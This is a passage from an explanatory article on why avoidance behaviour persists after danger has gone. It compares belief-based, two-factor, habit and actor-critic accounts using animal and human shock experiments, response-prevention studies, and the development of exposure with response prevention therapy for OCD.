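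How well a precaution protects the fear from extinction also depends on whether it rules out the threat or only reduces it. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018) compared the two kinds of behaviour. Ruling out the threat prevented extinction in both experiments. In the second experiment, behaviour that made the threat less severe prevented extinction in some participants but not in others. This fits the expectancy account, because someone whose precaution turns a strong shock into a weak one should still feel a weak shock if the danger is there. If they notice that they feel no shock, they can learn that the danger is absent.

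### Precautions against nothing

The situations that patients fear have often been harmless all along. In *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022) therefore gave people a precaution against a cue that had never come before a shock. Participants saw three coloured squares, only one of which was ever followed by a shock, and learned to prevent that shock by pressing a button under a light. The experimental group could then press the button for one of the harmless squares, but the control group could not. In the final test, without the button, the experimental group expected a shock after that square more than the control group did, because its ratings had stayed the same while the control group's had fallen.

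An earlier experiment and a replication had found similar results, but both had excluded about 28 per cent of the experimental group for not using the button on the harmless cue. Van Dis and colleagues excluded 32 of their 100 participants for various reasons. When they included them, the experimental group still gave higher ratings at the test, but the groups no longer differed in how their ratings had changed. The evidence that precautions preserve a belief over time is therefore weaker than the evidence that they leave people more worried than a comparison group.

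In the pooled data from the three experiments, with 213 people, about a quarter of those who used the button on the harmless cue came to expect a shock more than before, while almost nobody in the control group did. The worked example can't produce this result, because jumping can leave the dog's belief unchanged but can't strengthen it. Van Dis and colleagues suggest that people may adjust their beliefs to fit what they have been doing. The design also allows a simpler explanation. Participants knew that the button under the light would stop a shock, and until then it had lit up only for the dangerous square, so when it lit up for a harmless one, they could reasonably take this as a hint that a shock was coming.

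### Belief and bodily fear

The evidence is more consistent for what people expect than for how their bodies react. Lovibond and colleagues found protection from extinction in both skin conductance and ratings. Wong and Pittig found it only in the ratings, and van Dis and colleagues found no group difference in skin conductance at the test. Skin conductance is a noisy measure, so a real effect could be hard to detect. Avoidance may also mainly protect a belief about danger, with bodily fear following that belief only loosely.

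*Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training* describes an experiment in which participants could press a button to avoid a shock over many trials. Even after pressing it, they startled more strongly during the danger signals than between trials, and their skin conductance was higher than for a safe signal. They also still reported more fear at the end, although their ratings of fear and of the chance of a shock had fallen. This suggests that the response doesn't completely cancel the warning signal. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, any remaining expectation of shock should produce a small prediction error on each shock-free trial, so the signal should slowly lose strength even if the person avoids every time.

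## Is missing evidence the whole explanation?

If a warning signal slowly becomes less frightening even to an animal that avoids the shock every time, a dog that has jumped successfully hundreds of times may have little fear left but still jump. One explanation is an untested belief that the shock would otherwise come, but psychologists have offered others, some of which don't require the dog to believe anything about the shock.

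### Fear as the motive

Orval Mowrer proposed two-factor theory in 1947. As Krypotos and colleagues explain it, the animal first learns to fear the signal because a shock repeatedly follows it, which is the Pavlovian factor. It then does something that takes it away from the signal, and the drop in fear rewards that action, which is the instrumental factor. In Mowrer's view, the dog in the shuttle box is escaping a darkened compartment that frightens it, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

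This solved the behaviourists' problem of how a non-event could reinforce the jump, because relief is an event that occurs when the dog jumps. But it also makes the jump depend on fear, and the dog meets the signal without a shock on every successful trial. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, ten such trials would remove about nine-tenths of the fear, given the same learning rate as before and nothing to protect the signal from extinction. Solomon and Wynne's dogs should therefore have been jumping more slowly within a few days of their last shock, but they jumped faster.

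Because of the theory, therapists have also usually kept patients in a feared situation until the fear came down. If relief rewards whatever comes before it, a patient who leaves while still frightened should learn to leave. Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about as much whether they stopped at a high or low level of fear. Those results count against the idea that relief strongly reinforces behavior, but they don't settle whether fear starts the avoidance.

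### A jump too quick for fear

Solomon and Wynne answered the problem of fading fear with the principle of anxiety conservation. Fear takes time to build, because the heart and sweat glands react more slowly than the muscles. A dog that jumps two seconds into a ten-second warning escapes before much fear has developed. If extinction works only on fear that the signal has aroused, each quick jump leaves the dog's learned fear of the signal intact.

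The principle also implies that the jumping can recover after it slows. Fast jumps bring little relief because the dog has little fear to relieve, so it should gradually slow down. Eventually it waits long enough to become frightened, and the greater relief it gets from jumping makes it quick again for a while. Each slow trial reduces the fear somewhat, so the jumping should end, but that could take a very long time.

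This resembles the missing-evidence account, since in both the animal's successful avoidance keeps it from learning. But for Solomon and Wynne, the dog spends too little time with the signal, whereas for Seligman and Johnston, it never has a trial on which the shock would have come if the danger were real. An experimenter can separate these explanations by letting the response cancel the shock without ending the signal. Human experiments typically work this way, as Wong et al. point out, so participants have plenty of time to become afraid. They still expect the shock, so short exposure can't explain why that expectation persists.

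Another weakness of anxiety conservation is that it already needs some habit to work. If the dog jumps before it is afraid, fear can't be what makes it jump on that trial. The light going out must trigger the jump more directly. This is roughly what psychologists mean by a *habit*, which is a response that a cue sets off whether or not the animal currently expects or wants what the response brings.

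### Fewer shocks without a signal

Avoidance can also develop when there is no signal to fear. In *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction*, Herrnstein and Hineline (1966) gave rats shocks at random times, and a response only lowered the overall rate of shocks. Responding increased in all 15 learning curves obtained from the 16 rats, though the increase began at once in some and after a delay in others, and its steepness varied.

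When shocks come at random, no moment reliably precedes one, so the passage of time cannot serve as a warning, as it arguably does in Sidman's procedure. The simpler explanation is that less frequent shock is enough to reward a response.

Two-factor theorists haven't conceded the point. Baron and Perone (2001), in *Explaining avoidance*, argued that the theory is still viable and encourages researchers to look for stimuli that stand in for long-run consequences. A rat that has just responded will on average get fewer shocks soon afterwards than an idle rat, so the sensation of having responded could become less frightening than the sensation of having done nothing. Another defence, in Oxford University Press's student study aid *Chapter 10 Summary*, defines fear as a central state or an expectancy, so avoidance in an animal that shows no outward fear is no longer a counterexample. Both replies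 are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test because nobody can see either the signal or the fear.

Shock-frequency reduction explains why avoidance starts and why it continues while the current is on. It is less able to explain why Solomon and Wynne's dogs kept jumping after the current was turned off. The shock rate was then zero whether a dog jumped or stayed, so jumping no longer reduced it and should have stopped. On this account, a dog will keep jumping only if it still acts on the old shock rate for staying, and a dog that jumps every time never learns that the rate has changed. The account therefore relies on missing evidence to explain persistence.

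### How the fear can go and the jump remain

The *actor-critic model*, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s for control problems, is a more serious rival. It divides a learner into two parts. As *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes them, the critic learns how good or bad each situation is, and the actor uses the critic's predictions to learn, by trial and error, which response to choose. In a simple form, three updates follow each trial:

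δ = r + V(next) − V(signal)

V(signal) ← V(signal) + αδ

p(action) ← p(action) + βδ

δ is a prediction error, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The outcome r is −1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. V is the critic's value for a situation, and V(signal) is the nearest thing in the model to fear of the signal: −1 means that a shock seems certain, and 0 means that nothing bad is coming. V(next) is 0 here, because each trial ends in safety. The actor's preference for an action is p, and only the action that the dog has just taken gets updated. α and β are learning rates. The chance of jumping depends on the gap between the two preferences:

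chance of jumping = 1 / (1 + e^−(p(jump) − p(stay)))

This example uses invented numbers. α is 0.5, β is 3, and the dog starts with a preference of 3 for staying and 0 for jumping, since an untrained dog rarely jumps when a light goes out. The dog is too slow on its first two trials and then begins to jump.

| Trial | What happens | δ | V(signal) afterwards | p(jump) − p(stay) | Chance of jumping next |
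|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | | | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| **1** | Stays, shock | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| **2** | Stays, shock | −0.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 82% |
| **3** | Jumps, no shock | +0.75 | −0.38 | 3.75 | 98% |
| **4** | Jumps, no shock | +0.38 | −0.19 | 4.88 | 99.2% |
| **5** | Jumps, no shock | +0.19 | −0.09 | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| **6** | Jumps, no shock | +0.09 | −0.05 | 5.72 | 99.7% |
| **12** | Jumps, no shock | +0.001 | −0.001 | 6.00 | 99.75% |

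On trial 3 the signal has a value of −0.75 and no shock comes, so the error is positive and strengthens the preference for jumping. This positive error corresponds to relief in Mowrer's theory. The fear then halves with every jump, as critics of two-factor theory said it should, but the preference for jumping doesn't fall with it. By trial 12 the fear and the errors have practically disappeared and learning has stopped. The dog now fails to jump about once in 400 trials, or every 40 days at ten trials a day. In Mowrer's theory fear both teaches the dog to jump and motivates each jump, whereas in this model it is needed only for the learning, so the dog keeps jumping after the fear has faded.

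Suppose someone disconnects the current after trial 12. Jumping still produces no error, and staying produces almost none, because the critic's value for the signal is already close to 0 and no shock comes. The dog therefore learns almost nothing from staying. In the Bayesian example, a handful of unharmed stays ended the jumping, but here the dog can have all the evidence it was missing and go on jumping. A small penalty for jumping, such as a hundredth of a shock, makes little difference, because each stay then shifts the preferences by only a few hundredths and the gap between them is 6.

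This fits two facts about the dogs that a belief in danger does not explain well. They kept getting faster after their last shock, as the model does from trial 3 onwards. Most of them also kept jumping on ordinary trials even after a sheet of glass had held them in place and no shock had come.

The model fails on the punished dogs, though. If a jump lands the dog on an electrified floor, the first such jump has an error of −1 and cuts the gap from 6 to 3, and the next cuts it to 1.5. The model therefore predicts that the dog will stop jumping within a few trials, but most of the real dogs kept jumping. Two-factor theory does better here, since the punishment could have renewed the dogs' fear, and fear would prompt the jump they had learned. The simple model also doesn't reproduce the slow decline seen in most rodents, because nothing in it gradually weakens the preference. A modeller would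 have to add forgetting or something similar.

### Measuring fear apart from avoidance

The model requires that fear of the signal can shrink while avoidance stays strong. Leon Kamin, who had worked on the dogs, looked for this in rats with Brimer and Black in 1963. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes the experiment. The rats first learned to respond for food in one chamber. They then had 1, 3, 9 or 27 avoidance trials in a shuttle box, with a sound as the warning signal. The experimenters then returned the rats to the food chamber and played the sound from time to time while they were working. A frightened rat stops working for food, so the drop in responding measures fear independently of avoidance.

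After 27 trials, the sound interrupted the rats' work less than it did in animals with less training. Practice normally strengthens avoidance, so fear was weakening while the rats' avoidance was still successful and getting stronger.

The result is a problem for full protection from extinction as well as for two-factor theory. The shuttle response was no use in the food chamber. If the rats had kept their whole belief about what happens when they don't respond, the sound should have frightened them there as much as ever. But the fear had only weakened, which leaves room for partial protection, and 27 trials are few beside the long runs of the dogs. (The same paper describes dopamine release that begins to rise at the warning signal during avoidance, which its authors take as a sign that the animal comes to anticipate success. It also quotes Solomon's remark that his animals "learn to relax".)

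Experiments with people allow a sharper test, because an experimenter can tell them that the danger has gone. *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test with 25 patients and 25 control subjects. Electrodes on each wrist could deliver a shock, and each wrist had its own warning signal. Pressing a pedal with the foot on that side prevented the shock. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode and left the other live. A participant guided by the outcome should respond to the live side's signal and ignore the other one. This is an *outcome devaluation* test, which removes the reason for a response and then checks whether the response continues.

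Gillan and colleagues first ran the test after brief training, which *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* puts at three trials per signal. Both groups were able to hold back the needless presses. When the test was repeated after another 30 trials per signal, the patients made more needless presses than the controls. Yet the groups didn't differ in skin conductance, in knowledge of which signal went with which shock, or in how strongly they said they expected a shock. The needless presses were associated with a felt urge to respond.

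A defender of the belief account can object that pressing a pedal takes little effort. By the arithmetic of the earlier worked example, a person who is 99 per cent sure that the electrode is dead might still press, and a rating scale may not pick up a doubt that small. Doubt is also a prominent part of obsessive-compulsive disorder. But the objection does not easily explain the timing. A patient who distrusted the experimenters would have had the same reason to press after three trials as after 33, yet the extra presses appeared only after the long training. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* also notes that continued pressing takes mental effort, because a participant has to keep an outdated rule in mind.

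It is less clear how far the result extends. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* used the task again, with 37 patients and 33 comparison subjects in a scanner, and patients again had trouble stopping. Patients who formed habits showed more activity in the caudate nucleus, which earlier research had linked to goal-directed control, but no corresponding difference in the putamen, which researchers associate with building habits through practice. This suggests that the patients' problem may be difficulty using what they know to override habits, rather than a tendency to form strong ones.

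*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory by long training. One used this same shock task, and another replaced the shock with a loud noise. Thirty extra trials may be too few to make a habit in most people. The finding also did not extend to financial losses. In *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual*, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder showed extra habitual learning when the outcome was a reward but not when it was a loss of money. That study used a different kind of task that measured an earlier stage of learning and involved no overtraining, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

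If habits come first in some patients, their threatening beliefs may be a consequence of their compulsions rather than their cause, as is usually assumed. Gillan and Robbins (2014) suggest this in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*. Someone who finds herself checking the lock for the sixth time may conclude that burglary is a serious risk. Van Dis and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the volunteers who became more worried about a harmless square after taking precautions against it.

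### Which observations need a belief?

An untested belief and a trained preference can each explain why avoidance continues after the harm has stopped, but they lead to different predictions about other observations.

| Observation | Untested belief in danger | Habit, as in the actor-critic model |
|---|---|---|
| **Jumping goes on with the current off** | Explains it | Explains it |
| **Jumps get faster after the last shock** | Needs practice as an extra cause | Explains it |
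| **Dogs jump after glass has kept them in safely** | Explains it if jumping is cheap or the glass seems special | Explains it |
| **Expectation of shock returns when the button goes** | Explains it | Doesn't explain it without an addition |
| **People stop once the electrode is off** | Explains it | Doesn't explain it |
| **Patients go on pressing after long training** | Explains it only through a doubt too small to measure | Explains it |
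| **Dogs jump into a shock** | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it |

The best evidence for an untested belief is that Vervliet and Indekeu's participants rated the blue light as dangerous again once the red button was gone. A preference for pressing can't explain those ratings, because it doesn't affect what a person expects when pressing is impossible. The critic could explain them, but only if it assigns separate values to the blue light with and without the button. The value without the button would then stay where early training left it, because the person never meets that situation, so it would effectively be an untested fear.

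The dispute is partly about words. Moutoussis and colleagues use the term *effective belief* for whatever belief would lead a person to act as they do, whether or not they could report it. By that definition, a dog with a fixed preference for jumping has an effective belief that staying is dangerous, even if it has no fear. The distinction between a belief and a preference still matters in practice, because a belief that a person can state may change immediately, whereas a preference built up by practice may need practice to undo. In *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism*, participants' ratings of fear and of the chance of shock fell to the level of the safe signal once their electrode was disconnected.

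Besides habit, dislike and a general inclination to avoid may keep avoidance going after the expectation of harm has faded. Wong et al. describe experiments in which people, after extinction, still preferred a reward linked to a safe signal over an equally attractive one linked to the old danger signal. They may still have disliked the danger signal, since dislike tends to respond less to extinction than fear does. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, add that some people may be more inclined than others to avoid in many kinds of situations, even at the same level of fear. This inclination would show up early in training, whereas a habit should grow with repetition.

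### An experiment that separates them

Outcome devaluation changes what the learner expects without giving the response new consequences. If the response drops at once, expectation was driving it. Rats can't be told that an outcome has changed, so experimenters must change their expectations another way. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, rats pressed a lever to avoid unsignalled shocks, and each press also produced a safety signal. The experimenters then used morphine to change the signal's value for one group. In a test without the drug or the signal, this group pressed at the same rate as the controls. The rates differed only after the rats had again experienced the signal following a press. This suggests that the rats pressed out of habit rather than because of what they expected a press to bring, although the test changed the value of safety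 and not the value of shock.

A second way to test this is to keep the animal with the signal, block the response and withhold the shock until the fear has gone, and then let the animal respond again. If it still avoids, the cause can't be fear that never had a chance to extinguish. In rat studies described by Ball and Gunaydin, persistent avoidance went with more activity in the prelimbic cortex and the ventral striatum, whether or not a barrier had blocked the response. Only the rats that had been free to avoid during extinction also had more activity in the basal amygdala and less in the infralimbic cortex, which are signs of incomplete fear extinction. Persistence therefore seems to have at least two causes, and blocking the response removes one of them, incomplete fear extinction.

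Avoidance that remains after blocking may have causes other than habit. Ball and Gunaydin mention that fear may recover by itself with time, and that the animal may keep responding because doing so has no drawback. These causes can be hard to tell apart from habit, as in *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*. After extinction with a barrier, 37 per cent of the rats with 8 days of training still avoided, against 75 per cent of those with 20 days. A habit should also grow with training. But the 20-day rats were still more afraid at the end of extinction, and extending the extinction sessions prevented the harmful effects of the long training. More time with a harmless signal shouldn't do much to a response that doesn't depend on its outcome, so leftover fear may explain a good part of the difference.

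A cleaner experiment would combine these ideas. One group of animals gets short training and another gets long training. The experimenter blocks the response until an independent measure, such as Kamin's interruption of feeding, shows the same low fear in both groups, and checks again after a delay in case the fear has recovered. Then the response becomes available again, but with a drawback, such as taking the animal away from food. An animal that still slightly doubts it is safe should stop responding once the drawback outweighs the risk. If the long-trained animals keep responding after the short-trained ones have stopped, although they are no more afraid, habit is the better explanation.

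## Does preventing the avoidance response remove the fear?

If an animal stays afraid because it always leaves in time, making it stay might remove the fear. *Response prevention*, also called flooding, exposes the animal to the warning signal with the exit blocked and the harm switched off. Solomon and his colleagues blocked their dogs' way with a sheet of glass on some trials, but most of the dogs kept jumping. Later experimenters had more success with rats, using weaker shocks.

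The psychologist Morrie Baum introduced a much-copied version in 1966. His rats stood on a grid floor and learned to avoid shock by jumping onto a ledge. Once a rat was jumping reliably, Baum removed the ledge, turned off the current and kept the rat on the grid. He then put the ledge back, left the current off and watched how long the rat kept jumping. Rats that had been kept on the grid without the ledge stopped sooner than rats that went straight from training to this extinction test.

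The rats might have stopped sooner only because they had rested. Baum and Higgins tested this with 36 guinea pigs in *Extinction of an avoidance response using response prevention (flooding)* (1971). One group went straight to extinction, another spent 15 minutes shut in the fear compartment, and a third spent 15 minutes somewhere neutral. The animals kept in the fear compartment stopped avoiding fastest, so rest alone did not explain the effect.

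Baum also found that the longer he kept the rats on the grid, the faster they stopped jumping afterwards, and that rats with a more traumatic history of shock needed longer there. Both results would be expected if the rats were learning that the grid was safe. In the earlier worked example, a dog stopped jumping after five unharmed stays. If the shock were ten times worse and jumping took the same effort, the dog would need six. But the example doesn't support Solomon and Wynne's proposal that a severe shock makes the fear permanent.

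Researchers agree less on how much time is enough. *Extinction of the avoidance response and fear reduction through second-order conditioning* (Riddle, 1976) reviews an experiment with rats in which the total time mattered, however it was divided into trials, and about 50 seconds was sufficient. Baum and Higgins used 15 minutes. The right amount probably depends on the apparatus and the shock, so a figure from one laboratory won't carry over to another.

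### Does only the response go?

A rat that no longer jumps may still be afraid. It may have learned to do something else on the grid, such as freeze, and may keep doing that when the ledge is available again. The experimenter would then record the rat as cured even though it still expected a shock.

The objection that blocking avoidance may not remove the fear is older than Baum's experiments. In 1953 Page and Hall trained rats to leave a white compartment, then kept a door shut for half of them on the first five extinction trials. The blocked rats needed fewer trials to stop avoiding. Page repeated the experiment in 1955 and added a test in which the rats had to go back into the white compartment. The blocked rats took longer to enter it than the others, although they had stopped avoiding sooner.

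In Page's experiment, the unblocked rats needed more extinction trials, so they may have had more experience of the white compartment without shock by the time Page tested them. The blocked rats' extra fear could therefore come from a shorter extinction, and longer blocking might remove it.

In a study that Riddle reviewed, Spring, Prochaska and Smith blocked rats once for 25 minutes and then measured their fear separately. Rats that had explored the alley while they were shut in were less afraid than unblocked controls, while rats that had frozen, groomed or sniffed without moving about were more afraid. So response prevention can reduce fear, at least in some animals. It's less clear that exploring helped, because the experimenters didn't decide which rats explored, and calmer rats may have been more inclined to do so.

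Riddle then ran an experiment with 36 rats. A light warned them to leave a white compartment for a black one. For one group, the door stayed shut for 15 seconds on each of the first 20 extinction trials, a total of five minutes. Eight of these 12 rats met the criterion for extinction, compared with five of 12 controls. Riddle next measured fear by putting each rat, now hungry, in the black compartment, placing food in the white one and timing how long the rat took to go in.

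The blocked rats took 129 seconds on average and the controls took 117, but the difference was not significant. Blocking therefore weakened the avoidance without detectably changing the fear. With only 12 rats in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

A third group heard a tone with the light early in extinction, and these rats took an average of 49 seconds to go in. Riddle interpreted this as evidence that the tone had reduced their fear. But the group did not differ significantly from any other group, so the result is only suggestive.

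The avoidance response may also survive. In another test, a loud buzzer brought it back in all the groups of rats, even though the buzzer gave them no information about whether the grid was live. The response must still have been available to them.

In a 1979 review, Susan Mineka accepted that response prevention makes avoidance extinguish faster, but argued that fear and avoidance often don't change together, so a change in one is poor evidence of a change in the other. Vervliet and Indekeu, who cite her review, describe another problem with the early experiments. Researchers counted the trials an animal took to stop avoiding, but did not report how often it avoided at the start of the test. The animals never stopped immediately, so avoidance had presumably returned as soon as it was possible again.

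### Rats that go back to the platform

More recent experiments measure fear and avoidance in the same animals. Rodriguez-Romaguera, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *An Avoidance-Based Rodent Model of Exposure With Response Prevention Therapy*, used the platform task described earlier. For ten days, the rats heard nine 30-second tones a day, each ending in a shock through the floor. Then a transparent barrier blocked the platform for three days, and the rats heard 15 tones a day without shock. The next day, the experimenters removed the barrier and played the tone again.

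On the last day of training, the 59 rats spent an average of 83 per cent of the tone on the platform, compared with 38 per cent at the test. Freezing fell from 25 per cent of the tone to 6 per cent. By these averages, response prevention reduced both avoidance and fear.

Individual rats varied widely around this average, however. After three days behind the barrier, avoidance had fallen to less than 40 per cent of its earlier level in 32 rats, stayed above 80 per cent in 15, and was in between in the remaining 12. Throughout the barrier sessions, the 15 persistent rats had frozen more than the 32 successful ones, and in the first two sessions they had also spent more time looking towards the blocked platform.

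Since every rat had the barrier, the experiment can't show how much the barrier contributed. Some of the improvement might have occurred even with the platform open. The experiment does show that some rats can keep avoiding after the same treatment that leaves others calm, and that the rats that keep avoiding are usually more frightened.

Leftover fear might explain why the persistent rats avoid. Rodriguez-Romaguera and colleagues tested this by changing brain activity. They injected some rats with a drug that temporarily silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps assign value to actions. They gave other rats, which had already failed response prevention once, an extra barrier session while electrically stimulating the ventral striatum, a region that helps turn a warning into an action. They tested these rats the next day without stimulation.

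| Rats | Treatment | Time on platform | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Froze a lot behind the barrier** | Salt water | 64% | 40% |
| | Cortex silenced | 8% | 38% |
| **Froze little behind the barrier** | Salt water | 13% | 9% |
| | Cortex silenced | 52% | 8% |
| **Had failed response prevention** | Electrodes, no stimulation | 66% | 76% |
| | Stimulation | 0% | 82% |

In the first and third pairs of rows, avoidance nearly or completely disappeared while the rats went on freezing. In the middle pair, rats avoided more without being any more afraid. The groups had only five to ten rats each, but the differences in avoidance were large. An experimenter who sees that a rat stays off the platform therefore cannot infer that it has stopped being afraid. If it still freezes for four-fifths of the tone, it has not learned that the tone is harmless.

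Rodriguez-Romaguera and Quirk (2017), in *Extinction of Conditioned Fear and Avoidance*, treat fear as one of several causes of persistent avoidance. High fear predicted that avoidance would persist in their rats, but they note that other experiments have found persistent avoidance without raised fear in animals, healthy people and patients. In one of these, which used the same platform task, the rats' freezing extinguished completely while the platform was removed, but many of them went back to the platform when the experimenters put it back.

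### The button comes back

Vervliet and Indekeu tested whether people would do the same. In their first experiment, danger ratings jumped when the red button disappeared at the start of response prevention. The 20 participants then saw the blue and yellow lamps eight or 12 more times each, with no button and no shock, and their ratings and skin conductance gradually fell. Afterwards, the button returned for four trials with each colour, still with no shock.

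People started clicking again, less than in training but still more for the blue lamp than for the yellow one. Their danger ratings hardly changed while they had the button. When the experimenters removed it again, danger ratings for the blue lamp rose above their level at the end of extinction, but skin conductance didn't show a matching rise.

Because a button that appears and disappears is a conspicuous change, Vervliet and Indekeu ran a second experiment with another 20 people in which they left the button on the screen and asked participants not to click it. Nobody clicked. When participants were later told they were free to click, clicking returned again, though it had dropped further from its training level than in the first experiment. People may learn something from leaving a working button unused that they can't learn when the button is absent.

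The longer extinction may also have helped. In the second experiment, when people lost the button again, ratings rose clearly only in the group given eight trials. This is weak evidence, because each group had about ten people and there was no such difference in the first experiment.

The experiments have three limitations. Participants still rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than the yellow one over the last few extinction trials, so fear had not extinguished completely. Clicking also had no penalty, so, as in the earlier worked example, even a small remaining doubt could justify it. Finally, every participant had response prevention, so the data cannot show how much more they would have clicked without it.

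Response prevention did reduce clicking for the yellow lamp, which never came before a shock. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about general anxiety had been more likely to click for this lamp, and their clicking fell more after extinction.

### Why fear comes back

Psychologists have known since Pavlov that extinguished responses can return. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) describes several forms of the *return of fear*, in which a tone that came before a shock loses its effect through extinction and later regains it.

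- **Spontaneous recovery.** Time passes after extinction, and the tone frightens the animal again. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test trial could be as strong as at the end of conditioning, though it usually wasn't on the second.
- **Renewal.** The experimenter conditions the fear in one chamber, extinguishes it in another and then returns the animal to the first, where the fear reappears. It can also reappear in a third chamber that the animal has never been in.
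- **Reinstatement.** The animal gets a few shocks on their own after extinction, and the tone becomes frightening again. Usually this happens only if the shocks come in the place where the experimenter later tests the tone.

In Bouton's explanation, extinction teaches the animal a second lesson without erasing the first, so the tone becomes ambiguous, like a word with two meanings. The animal retrieves one meaning or the other depending on the *context*, which includes the surroundings, the time and the state of the animal's body. The second lesson depends more on context than the first. A rat that learns to fear the tone in one chamber will usually fear it in another, but a rat that learns the tone is harmless may still fear it outside the chamber where it learned this.

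The evidence is strong that some fear learning survives extinction. In one experiment, rats had eight conditioning trials and 84 extinction trials. They showed no fear after about 20 extinction trials, yet the fear returned when they went back to the original chamber. Other experimenters found this effect, called renewal, after more than 160 extinction trials. No new shock had taught these rats to be afraid, so they must have kept at least part of the original learning. Some of it may still have been erased, because the fear that returns can be weaker than the original.

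Bouton also cites an experiment on extinguishing an action, in which rats pressed a lever for heroin and cocaine. The pressing carried over fully to a different chamber, where it extinguished once the drug stopped coming. When the rats returned to the training chamber, still without the drug, they pressed about as much as they had at the start of extinction.

The same approach may explain why calming drugs can make response prevention less effective. Experimenters kept rats on a once-dangerous grid for five minutes a day over four days and gave some of them diazepam, a tranquilliser. Afterwards the undrugged rats avoided least. The rats given diazepam avoided more, especially at the higher dose, but still less than rats that had no response prevention. The drugged rats may have learned only that the grid was safe while they were drugged. They may also have been too calm to learn much, since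 a rat that doesn't expect a shock is not surprised when none comes.

Fear doesn't always return after extinction. Rats in a ledge box like Baum's showed almost no recovery of fear the day after ordinary extinction. A history of avoidance doesn't seem to make the return of fear worse, either. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found that rats that had kept their platform during extinction were no easier to frighten again with a few new shocks than yoked rats that had never been able to avoid. The experimenters had expected them to be easier to frighten, but in one experiment the yoked rats were more disturbed. A test a week later also found no difference in spontaneous recovery.

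### Safe with the exit closed

Bouton's account suggests that an available exit could be part of the context, and Vervliet and Indekeu offer this as one explanation for their results. A rat behind the barrier learns about the tone while it cannot reach the platform, and once the barrier is removed, the situation resembles training again. Rodriguez-Romaguera and colleagues found that both successful and persistent rats pressed less for food at the test even before the first tone, and they suggested that the rats took the missing barrier as a sign that the shock was back.

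Response prevention shows the animal only that the signal is safe in that place, at that time, with the exit closed. Whether the animal infers that the signal is also safe with the exit open depends on what it believed beforehand. We can quantify this by adding a third hypothesis to the earlier example.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dog assigns a 98 per cent probability to the danger always being present, 1 per cent to its being gone for good, and 1 per cent to its being gone only while the exit is closed. The last possibility is reasonable because the dog never saw a closed exit while the shocks were on. As before, if there is danger, staying brings a shock 90 per cent of the time.

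| Unharmed stays with the exit closed | Belief in danger, exit closed | Belief in danger, exit open |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **1** | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| **2** | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| **3** | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| **5** | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| **20** | Almost 0 | 0.50 |

After five stays behind the glass, the dog is practically certain that it is safe there, and it would look calm. It still thinks a shock is as likely as not once the glass is removed, so it jumps. "The shock is gone for good" and "the shock is gone while the exit is closed" both predict no shock behind the glass, so further stays can't change their relative probability. A dog that began by thinking the second idea ten times less likely than the first would end up thinking there was a 9 per cent chance of danger, which is enough to justify an easy jump.

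One unharmed stay with the exit open lowers the belief in danger from 0.5 to 0.09, which 20 stays behind the glass can't do. After three stays with the exit open, a jump that is a thousandth as bad as a shock is no longer worth making. The participants in Vervliet and Indekeu's second experiment came closest to staying with the exit open, since the button was in front of them the whole time. But they had been asked not to click it, and some may have assumed that the experimenters had turned off the shock while the request was in force.

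## How well does exposure with response prevention work in people?

Before the mid-1960s, psychiatrists had little to offer people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Kringlen followed 82 patients for 13 to 20 years and found significant improvement in only 21. One theory of the time also discouraged therapists from interfering with rituals. It held that rituals were a defence that strengthened the patient's weak ego boundaries, so preventing them could cause psychosis (Salkovskis, 1999, *Understanding and treating obsessive compulsive disorder*).

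The psychologist Victor Meyer tried preventing hospital patients from performing their obsessional rituals, and published the results in 1966. According to *Behavior Therapy for OCD*, the success of flooding in animals had influenced him, and the treatment partly succeeded. In *Treating obsessional problems using cognitive-behavioral therapy*, Salkovskis and Wahl point out that the title of Meyer's paper, *Modification of expectations in cases with obsessional rituals*, emphasized what patients expected. Some patients say they perform their rituals to avert a disaster, but as long as they keep performing them, they can't find out whether the disaster would happen without them.

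In the 1970s Jack Rachman and his colleagues developed a less demanding version for outpatients, which became *exposure with response prevention* (ERP). Salkovskis reports that it worked without causing psychosis or replacing old symptoms with new ones. Much like their patients, the clinicians who had warned against it could not find out whether preventing a ritual did harm until someone tried it.

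### One course of treatment

Suppose a woman believes that germs from the floor will make her seriously ill, and she washes for an hour whenever she might have touched it. Her treatment could follow the schedule from *Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Exposure and Ritual Prevention, Clomipramine, and Their Combination* (Foa, Liebowitz and colleagues, 2005).

1. In two opening sessions, the therapist asks what sets off the washing and what she thinks would happen without it. They arrange the situations she avoids by how much they would distress her.
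2. She then has a two-hour session every weekday for three weeks. She starts with something moderately distressing, such as touching the sole of her shoe, and reaches the situation she fears most by the sixth session. That might be pressing her palms to the floor of a public toilet. In each session she also imagines falling ill.
3. She gives up her washing rituals for the whole three weeks, and does up to two hours of similar exercises at home each day. The therapist discusses with her how her predictions compare with what has happened.
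4. In the fourth week the therapist visits her home twice, for four hours in all, and she practises there.
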